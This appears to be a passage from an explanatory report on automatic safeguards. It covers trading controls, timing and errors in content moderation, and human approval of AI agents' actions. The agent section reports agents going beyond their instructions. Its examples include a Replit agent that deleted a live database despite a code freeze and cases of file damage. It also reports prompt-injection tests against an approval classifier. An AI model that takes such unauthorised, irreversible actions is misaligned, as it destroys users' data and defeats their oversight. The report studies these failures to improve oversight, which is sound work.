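### What supervisors have found since Citigroup's error

In August 2025, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reported on ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's servers.

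The weaknesses were mostly in the work supporting those controls. Some firms tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions or had out-of-date policies. At others, it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff knew too little about the programs to challenge traders. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

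This is encouraging, but ten firms are a small sample. The regulator relied on documents, data requests and meetings, and does not mention testing the firms' systems with deliberately faulty orders. Knight's controls had also looked adequate to its own reviewers.

EU supervisors examined these controls in 2024 because of the 2022 crash in Nordic shares. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, concludes that most firms have built the controls into their trading but that their practices vary and are "not always robust". It says firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case a program gets stuck in a loop, as Knight's did. It also says traders should have to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order details. Citigroup's trader might have noticed the mistake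 that way.

The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms. It also says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

### What regulators say about AI in trading

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU directive behind it mentions AI, but both apply to trading programs that use it. ESMA (2026) cited the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" when it announced its briefing. Some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to decide what to trade. A conventional program then turns the decision into orders, often without human involvement.

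Under this arrangement, a firm can let AI make trading decisions while keeping fixed limits on which orders reach the market. If the model suddenly generates orders to sell ten times as much as usual, the order checks and exposure limits apply as they would to a person's orders. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated decisions when they set these limits.

Firms also have to decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests. The briefing suggests retesting after retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. It says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. An explanation may help staff choose limits beforehand and investigate afterwards, but Knight's experience suggests it will usually come too late to stop a fast error.

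The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's stricter duties do not apply and the practice is regulated mainly by trading rules. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

Those rules mainly limit each firm separately. If twenty firms' models all sold in response to the same news, every firm could stay within its limits while the market collapsed. Only the exchange could then stop the fall, so it is important to know whether exchange pauses work.

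### When an automatic stop causes harm

A stop protects the firm that uses it but can leave others worse off. WatersTechnology reported that during the 2010 crash, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares held back when prices reached their own safety thresholds. Each decision was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left so few buyers that some sellers got less than a penny a share.

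Stopping trading on one exchange can also send sellers to others. According to Compliance Week, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) raised the question of whether the crash became worse because some exchanges slowed trading in a share while others carried on. That possibility is a reason to pause all exchanges together rather than to abandon pauses.

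Blocking an order can also leave a firm exposed to losses. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, so a block on the whole order would have left the bank unprotected until the trader entered it correctly. If share prices had fallen by 4% in that time, the delay would have cost about $2.3 million on $58 million of shares, far less than the $48 million Citigroup lost. But a firm that needed to sell $5 billion of shares to protect itself could lose $200 million in the same fall, and for that firm a block might be worse than a modest error.

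One remedy is to block only orders that would increase the firm's total exposure and allow orders that reduce it. This works only if the firm's record of its exposure is correct, and a fault might also affect that record. The EU rules require firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market. They also let a firm send a blocked order in exceptional cases, but only after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has approved it.

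The evidence on exchange pauses is mixed. Prices recovered just after the five-second pause in 2010, but nobody can know whether they would have recovered without it. A new system in China did much worse in January 2016. It paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the system after four days of use. Investors may have rushed to sell after the first pause because they feared being unable to sell later, but prices might have fallen sharply anyway. Still, the threat of closing for the day gives investors a much stronger reason to rush than a short pause does.

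False stops also create pressure to loosen limits, much as police forces objected to a higher match threshold when it gave them fewer leads. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock if its price moved 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the limit to 15%. Nobody reviewed it when markets calmed down. On the day of the error in 2022, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days later.

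## Content moderation before and after publication

A stock exchange can halt trading in every share at once, but a social media platform can't stop everyone posting while it investigates a problem. It has to deal with posts one by one, and it can err by leaving up a harmful post or taking down a lawful one. Both mistakes get harder to repair with time, because other people copy the harmful post and the lawful one loses its audience.

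### Where a platform can act

A platform can first act at upload, before anyone else sees the post. Software calculates a hash of the file, which is a string of numbers, and compares it with the hashes of material that moderators have already banned. Some hashes change completely if somebody alters a single pixel, but a small edit changes a perceptual hash only slightly, so perceptual hashes can also catch cropped or blurred copies. The platform has to choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, with the same trade-off between missed and false matches that police face when they set a match threshold. New material has no hash on file, so the platform has to use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules.

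The platform can also publish a post but limit its spread, for example by keeping it out of recommendations until someone has checked it. It can remove the post later, after a classifier or a user flags it. If the removal was a mistake, it can restore the post on appeal.

Suppose a gunman films an attack a few days before an election. An admirer uploads a cropped copy of the video, and a journalist uploads a report that uses ten seconds of the footage to show that the police arrived late. The table traces how a platform could miss the copy and wrongly remove the report.

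| Stage | Admirer's cropped copy | Journalist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Gets through, because cropping has changed the hash | The filter may block it, because the footage matches the banned video |
| Limited spread | Few people see it if the platform holds it back for review | Followers can find it, but it reaches few new people |
| Removal after detection | A moderator removes it after a complaint, but other users have saved it | A hurried moderator sees the gunman and removes it |
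| Appeal | The admirer uploads a new version instead | The platform restores it after the election |

Limiting the spread harms the journalist less than blocking does, and it gives moderators time to find the copy. But a journalist who doesn't notice the limit can't challenge it.

### Fast and slow posts

An hour's delay does more harm with some posts than with others. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modelled this in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* by treating a harmful post as one that prompts other harmful posts, each of which can prompt more.

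In their model, n is the average number of harmful posts that one post prompts directly if nobody removes it. It is below 1, so every chain eventually dies out. The half-life is the time a post takes to prompt half of those direct responses. If the platform removes the post after a delay of Δ, the number of direct responses falls from n to m:

m = n × [1 − (c ÷ (c + Δ))^θ]

Here c is 30 seconds, roughly the wait before people start to respond, and θ measures how quickly they lose interest. The half-life determines θ:

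half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)

A chain in which each post prompts n others contains 1 ÷ (1 − n) posts on average, including the first. Removal shortens it to 1 ÷ (1 − m), so the harm reduction, the share of the chain that removal prevents, is:

harm reduction = (n − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Schneider and Rizoiu cite typical half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter (now X) and 8.8 days on YouTube. The table shows the results of their formula for one post on each platform, with n set to 0.75 for both.

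| Platform removes the post after | Harm reduction, half-life of 24 minutes | Harm reduction, half-life of 8.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 56% | 68% |
| 24 hours | 42% | 64% |
| 1 week | 34% | 60% |

Without removal, either chain would contain four posts on average. Removal after 24 hours cuts the fast chain to about 2.3 posts and the slow one to about 1.5. Removal after one hour instead would increase the reduction by 14 percentage points for the fast chain but by less than five for the slow one. A moderator with both posts in the queue should usually review the fast-spreading one first.

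The slow column probably makes early removal look more urgent than it is. Because c is only 30 seconds, the formula puts 28% of a post's direct responses in the first hour, even when the half-life is 8.8 days. A video that people find gradually through search would get a much smaller share of its responses in that hour.

The chain's tendency to grow also matters. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets with the hashtag #climatescam or #americafirst. They estimated that removal within 24 hours would cut the harm by 29% for typical #climatescam posts and by 13% for typical #americafirst posts, even though the #climatescam posts had the shorter half-life. The #climatescam posts had a higher n (0.75, against 0.44), so each response that removal prevented would have led to a longer chain. Late removal can therefore still be worthwhile for the posts that spread most.

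These results assume that the platform removes every harmful follow-up after the same delay, which is optimistic when people are trying to evade a ban. The model also counts posts without measuring how much harm each one does. An intimate picture sent to a victim's employer may do great harm even if nobody shares it.

### How long removal takes in practice

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024. They used records that platforms file under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online services handle illegal content and users' complaints. The expected time from publication to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

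The YouTube figure mainly reflects copyright claims, which made up about 92% of its cases. The expected delay for hate speech on YouTube was 12 days. The data also leave out most moderation, because platforms class more than 99% of the content they act on as breaking their own rules rather than as illegal.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. An average delay under nine hours cut the spread by roughly 95% or more. With an average delay of a day, the number of people who saw illegal posts fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal barely reduced the amount of illegal material in circulation. The simulation left out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user doesn't follow, and these recommendations could make late removal even less effective.

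Most of the delay in moderating a post seems to come before the platform knows about it. Once someone reports a post, most platforms have a median response time of under 24 hours, according to their own figures for 2024. Finding posts sooner would therefore reduce the delay more than hiring more people to answer complaints.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the time of the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, found that even fairly quick removal came too late to prevent wide engagement. In normal times, half of the posts that disappeared did so within about 21 hours. The posts in the study had collected 10.9 million engagements, such as likes, comments and shares, before they were removed.

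The study proposes that platforms recommend new posts more slowly and use software to predict which few will go viral, so that a person can check those before they spread. This would give moderators time, much as a trading pause gives buyers time to come forward. It would also delay urgent posts such as flood warnings, so a platform would need a way to let those from reliable sources through.

### Livestreams and their copies

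A livestream gives a platform the least time to act, because viewers see the event as it happens. But in the best-known case, most views came after the broadcast.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. According to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended, 29 minutes after the video started. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, at least 95% of them after the broadcast ended.

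In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others that had got through. The filter stopped about four in five of these copies. Facebook did not say how many people watched the other 300,000, which would best measure the harm.

A faster response could have prevented many of the 4,000 views. To prevent the copies, Facebook would have had to end the broadcast before anyone saved it, but someone had posted a link to a copy on the forum 8chan before Facebook knew about the video. In 2022 the streaming service Twitch cut off a gunman's broadcast in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes, but copies still multiplied on other platforms (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*).

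Limiting a livestream to a small audience does not prevent harm either. On 18 September 2026, a 13-year-old in Rome stabbed his teacher while broadcasting to a small group on Telegram, according to GNET's *The Centocelle School Attack and the Consolidation of Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2026). A classmate disarmed him, and the teacher survived with fairly minor injuries.

Three days later GIFCT, an organisation through which technology companies share hashes of terrorist material, started a joint response to an attack in Rome, presumably this one. Its members added some 42 visually distinct items to the shared database in about 23 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). After an attack in Bistrița, Romania, the following month, GIFCT counted only three in 28 hours. These figures count different versions rather than copies or views, so they do not measure how far the material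 spread. They do give some idea of the work involved, since other platforms may need a new hash to block an edited version.

Shared hashes can't stop the original broadcast, because a hash can only be made from a video that already exists. During the broadcast, a platform depends on classifiers, viewers' reports and moderators, and any of them can fail. In August 2026, a blogger harmed himself during a TikTok livestream. The stream continued for 15 minutes, according to *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue* (Wells, 2026). TikTok attributed the delay in removing it to a moderator's error, according to *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

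Ending such a stream protects viewers but leaves the person in danger, and it may cut off friends who could have sent help. The platform therefore needs to alert emergency services as well as stop the broadcast.

### Evidence on wrongful removals

In 2020 YouTube suddenly lost many of its human reviewers when it sent them home because of the pandemic. Rather than remove fewer videos, it let software remove many without a human check. It accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

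The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the numbers of appeals and restored videos come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
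| Videos restored after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Restored videos as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's removals doubled, but successful appeals almost quadrupled. Users appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, so greater willingness to appeal probably doesn't explain the increase. A larger share of removals were almost certainly mistakes when software worked alone. YouTube limited the harm from these mistakes by issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to a channel's closure, only when a person had reviewed the video or the software was very confident.

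Today's classifiers are much more capable than the software of 2020, but platforms still reverse many moderation decisions. In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and won about 30% of the time, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals. The reversed decisions include account suspensions and limits on posts' visibility as well as removals.

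A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body, though its decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, published its figures for April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left the content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
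| Platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These disputes show mistakes both in removing content and in leaving it up, and the centre disagreed with platforms more often about the latter. In more than 7,000 other cases, mainly account suspensions, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default, without judging whether the original removal was right. If those cases counted as mistakes, platforms would have lost 88% of all disputes instead of 59%.

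### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Appeals cover only the cases that somebody bothered to appeal. The overall error rate for removals is:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of removals that users appeal, r is the share of those appeals that rightly succeed, and u is the share of all other removals that were wrong. For YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, a was about 2.9% and r was about 50%, assuming that its reviewers decided the appeals correctly. The first term is therefore 1.4%. The overall error rate was 3.4% if 2% of the other removals were wrong, and 21% if 20% were wrong. It therefore depends almost entirely on u, which cannot be measured from appeals.

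Appeals could be misleading in either direction. Spammers who know they broke the rules often open a new account instead of appealing, so the people who appeal probably have better cases than average, which would make u lower than r. But many people with good cases don't know they can appeal, or don't think one holiday photograph is worth the trouble.

The Appeals Centre's cases are even less typical, because they come from users who were still unhappy after the platform's decision and found an outside body, and some come from organised groups. Its 52% figure is good evidence that platforms wrongly remove some lawful and permitted posts, but not that half of all removals are wrong.

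Independent reviewers could settle much of this by checking random samples of, say, 2,000 removed posts and another set of posts left up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Meta was arguing for looser rules at the time, so an outside check would be more credible.

Large platforms now publish their DSA reports in a common format, which the European Commission says makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions. But a platform can remove more posts because it has more harmful ones, better detection or a less careful filter, and readers can't tell which from the volume alone.

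### What an appeal cannot restore

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained to it that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the photographer had blurred the picture as Meta's rules required. The centre disagreed with Meta, which restored the photograph in March 2026. An artistic photograph may lose little value in three months, so restoring it undid most of the harm.

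The journalist's report on the election is different because it was meant to inform voters, who have already voted. On a platform where a post gets half its responses in 24 minutes, even an appeal that succeeds the next morning comes after most people have turned to newer posts. Feeds tend to favour recent posts, so the restored report reappears on the journalist's page but doesn't return to the top of other people's feeds.

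Other losses can be just as hard to reverse. A rival may have published the story first, or the journalist may avoid such footage next time.

Besides restoring the post, the platform could recommend the report again as if it were new, or notify the journalist's followers. This would help if the story is still relevant, but not if people needed it to decide how to vote and the polls have closed. When a post is tied to a date, the platform needs to hear the appeal before that date. Asking users when a post will stop being useful would be a simple way to put urgent appeals first, though some would exaggerate the urgency.

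### The case against filtering before publication

Blocking at upload prevents users from saving copies before removal, but it resembles prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. In *Near v Minnesota* (1931) the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers they found malicious or scandalous. The court preferred to let people publish and face the legal consequences afterwards, though it allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. The doctrine limits governments, so it covers laws that require filters but not a private platform's decision to use them.

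The objection to blocking material before publication is partly that fewer people can see a mistake. When a court punishes a newspaper for an article, readers can judge the article and criticise the court, but when a filter blocks an article, often only the author knows. The author also has to work to get it published, and may give up.

Wrongly blocking posts before publication does more harm at scale. Prosecuting a publisher takes months, which discourages governments from doing it often, whereas blocking one more post takes almost no effort. If a platform received 100 million lawful uploads a day (an invented figure) and its filter wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would stop 100,000 lawful posts every day.

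Defenders of filters reply that some uploads do irreparable harm. Once strangers have saved an intimate picture or a recording of child abuse, the victim can never get it back, and punishing the uploader doesn't change that. In terms of the harm model, even immediate correction can't remove most of the damage.

This reply is strongest for exact copies of material that people have already reviewed, because the filter is repeating a human decision and almost no context would make a recording of child abuse acceptable. It is weaker for attack footage, because the same ten seconds can be propaganda in one video and evidence in another. It is weakest for new material that only a classifier has checked. A platform could reasonably block exact copies of abuse images at upload, hold suspected attack footage for a quick human check, and publish most other doubtful posts with limited reach until someone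 has reviewed them.

The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to copyright in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022. Poland had challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which requires large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. The court accepted that platforms would in practice need automatic filters, and that these restricted free expression. It still upheld the article because of the limits that came with it:

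- A filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, so that it does not block lawful ones.
- Platforms do not have to block material if they would need to make their own independent assessment of whether it is lawful.
- Rights holders must first supply the relevant information about their works.
- Users must have a quick and effective way to complain.

The judgment concerns copyright, so it doesn't directly decide what filters may do about terrorism or abuse. It is also hard to put into practice. A parody can contain the same music as a pirated copy, and a program that only compares sounds can't tell them apart. Germany's law under the directive partly addresses this by presuming that some short extracts are lawful. Platforms generally have to keep these online until they have decided the complaint.

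### Removal deadlines

A law can set a time limit for platforms to remove content instead of requiring them to use filters. The main current rules in the US and the EU differ in which event starts the time limit.

| Law | Material | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative |
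| EU regulation on terrorist content online (2021) | Terrorist material | 1 hour | An order from a national authority |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | All illegal content | "Expeditiously", with no fixed time | The platform becoming aware of the illegal content |

The Take It Down Act has required platforms to run a system for removal requests since 19 May 2026. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies of the reported content. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

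None of these deadlines runs from publication, so a short one can achieve less than it seems. Suppose a post has a half-life of 24 minutes and the first complaint arrives after 10 hours. Under Schneider and Rizoiu's formula, 72% of the post's direct responses have already happened by then. If the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, the figure rises to 79%. A one-hour deadline would hold it at 72%, preventing only about 7% of the responses. Those two days still matter a great deal to the person in an intimate image, because each new viewer could be a colleague or relative.

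A short deadline can also cause wrongful removals. Germany once required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines for systematic failures. A platform that can be fined for leaving up an illegal post but not for removing a lawful one will tend to remove both. France passed a similar law in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck down the deadlines. As Truong and colleagues explain, the council objected that platforms would have to judge difficult cases themselves, without time to wait for a court.

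The Take It Down Act has some of the same weakness. It protects platforms that remove a post in good faith, even if the post turns out to be lawful, and it doesn't require them to let the person who posted it appeal. Someone could use a false request to take down an embarrassing but lawful video. Congress could add a right of appeal without extending the 48-hour removal deadline, because platforms would hear appeals after removing the post.

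## When an AI agent should wait for approval

If a moderation filter removes a post by mistake, the platform can usually put it back. An AI agent can email customers, delete their records or change a live website, and may take dozens of such actions before anyone checks them. Its user has to decide which actions should wait for approval.

### The agent's cycle and four chances to step in

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to change files, accounts or other systems. Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks one to remove duplicate guests from the booking system. The agent first plans to find guests who appear twice, merge their bookings and delete the spare records. It then searches the guest list through a tool call (a request to another program), which returns 340 pairs. The agent uses this result to choose its next step, perhaps deleting the first spare record, and repeats the cycle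 until it judges the task complete.

The owner can step in at four points.

| Point | What the owner sees | What the owner might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | "Match guests by surname and address" | The plan would merge a mother and daughter who live together |
| Approving each action | "Delete guest record 4127" | Very little, without looking up the record |
| Watching and interrupting | Deletions appearing on the screen | Too many deletions, once some have happened |
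| Reading the log afterwards | A list of 340 deletions | Any of the errors, but too late to prevent them |

Many people oversee agents both during and after a task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% interrupt or redirect agents during a task and 52% check the result afterwards. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

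### What each kind of oversight costs

Approving every action takes time, and the agent does nothing while it waits. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users could not start a large task and walk away. If a user went to lunch just before the agent asked for approval, it would make no progress until they returned.

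Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the aim of working faster.

Checking only at the end creates a different problem, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. If the agent matches the wrong guests at step 5, everything it does with those guests up to step 30 may need redoing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that schedules checks during a task to minimise the total time. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took about 14% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

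A simpler version of the calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step takes s seconds, and a small share p of steps go wrong. If the user checks every k steps, an error spoils about half an interval on average, so the extra time per step is roughly:

c ÷ k + p × s × k ÷ 2

This is lowest when k = √(2c ÷ (p × s)). If a check takes one minute, a step takes 20 seconds and 2% of steps contain errors (all invented figures), the user should check about every 17 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval doubles to about 35 steps. More reliable agents need fewer checks, but only if the only harm from a mistake is lost time. If step 12 deletes live data, the user needs to check before it runs, whatever the schedule.

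Reading only the log involves no waiting, but by then every harmful action has taken effect.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless.

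Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests. The 39% suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them, but it does not measure how many dangers they catch, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. A plan also describes what the agent is trying to do, which may be unclear from a single command.

To measure carelessness, researchers need requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

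The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data may do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

People also did much better in a shorter experiment with plainer descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. They had good reason to stay alert, because there were only 18 actions and more than a third overstepped.

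Other participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved many actions they should have refused. Reducing the number of requests does not guarantee that people will read the remaining ones better.

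Some approval requests give even a careful user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they do not show whether automatic approval is riskier than reviewing each request.

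Developers who review an agent's code closely do not necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70%, against 43%), and the association held after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

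### What interruptions can and cannot prevent

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

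Anthropic plausibly interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening. But many interruptions have little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues' respondents also intervened more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

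Interrupting works best when an agent gradually drifts from the task, because the user has time to notice. It is a poor defence against a single destructive command, which can finish before the user reacts. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Such commands seem to be rare. Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic's own model made these judgments from limited context, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and their rarity makes them harder for a tired person to spot.

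### Letting software approve the routine actions

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which software makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its three levels of checking. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. A classifier checks everything else, including commands and changes to outside systems. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval.

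| Test of the classifier | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions wrongly allowed, when the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 real cases | 17% |
| Attempts to send out private data wrongly allowed | 1,000 artificial cases | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary accidents but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it delete a colleague's work.

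In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Also requiring approval from these inattentive testers would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic's evidence from real work also favors automatic approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

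The company also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval. But an average of only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any approval checks, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

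Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Automatic approval became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The earlier figures on how often people switch off manual approval therefore date from when manual approval was the default.

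Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the results with paid testers, this is good advice only if people review such changes much more carefully. They may do so, since 77% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

### An example with 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task, and the 25th, 75th, 125th and 175th are dangerous. If the user must approve every action and behaves like Anthropic's testers, they have a 17% chance of stopping the first dangerous one and a 5% chance of stopping each of the others. On average, the user stops 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 of the four. The chance that all four go through is about 71%.

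Now suppose fixed rules send only 10 actions to the user, including three of the four dangerous ones. The fourth goes ahead without approval because nobody foresaw it. With so few requests, the user can spend a minute on each, and this extra care stops 80% of the dangerous actions among them (an invented figure).

| Arrangement | Requests | Reading time | Dangerous actions stopped in advance, on average |
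|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 10 seconds each | 200 | 33 minutes | 0.3 of 4 |
| Selected actions, with a user no more careful than a tester early in a session | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 0.5 of 4 |
| Selected actions, with a careful user | 10 | 10 minutes | 2.4 of 4 |
| Log only, 10 seconds an entry | 0 | 33 minutes, afterwards | 0 of 4 |

Someone approving all 200 actions would have to stop 60% of the dangerous ones to do as well as the careful user who receives only 10 requests. Yan's participants stopped about that share over 18 actions, but the testers stopped far less after 50. Asking for approval of only selected actions is therefore better for long tasks, provided that the user spends the saved time reading the requests and the selection rules cover most of the dangers.

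Whoever reads the log may eventually find all four errors, but by then the agent will have taken 175 actions since the first error, and some of those actions may depend on it.

If the classifier did as well here as it did against the commands in the testers' study, it would block 3.6 of the four on average and wrongly block about one harmless action. A sensible arrangement would let it handle most of the 200 actions and send the user only those that are hard to undo, affect other people or go beyond the request. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

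### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. But it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

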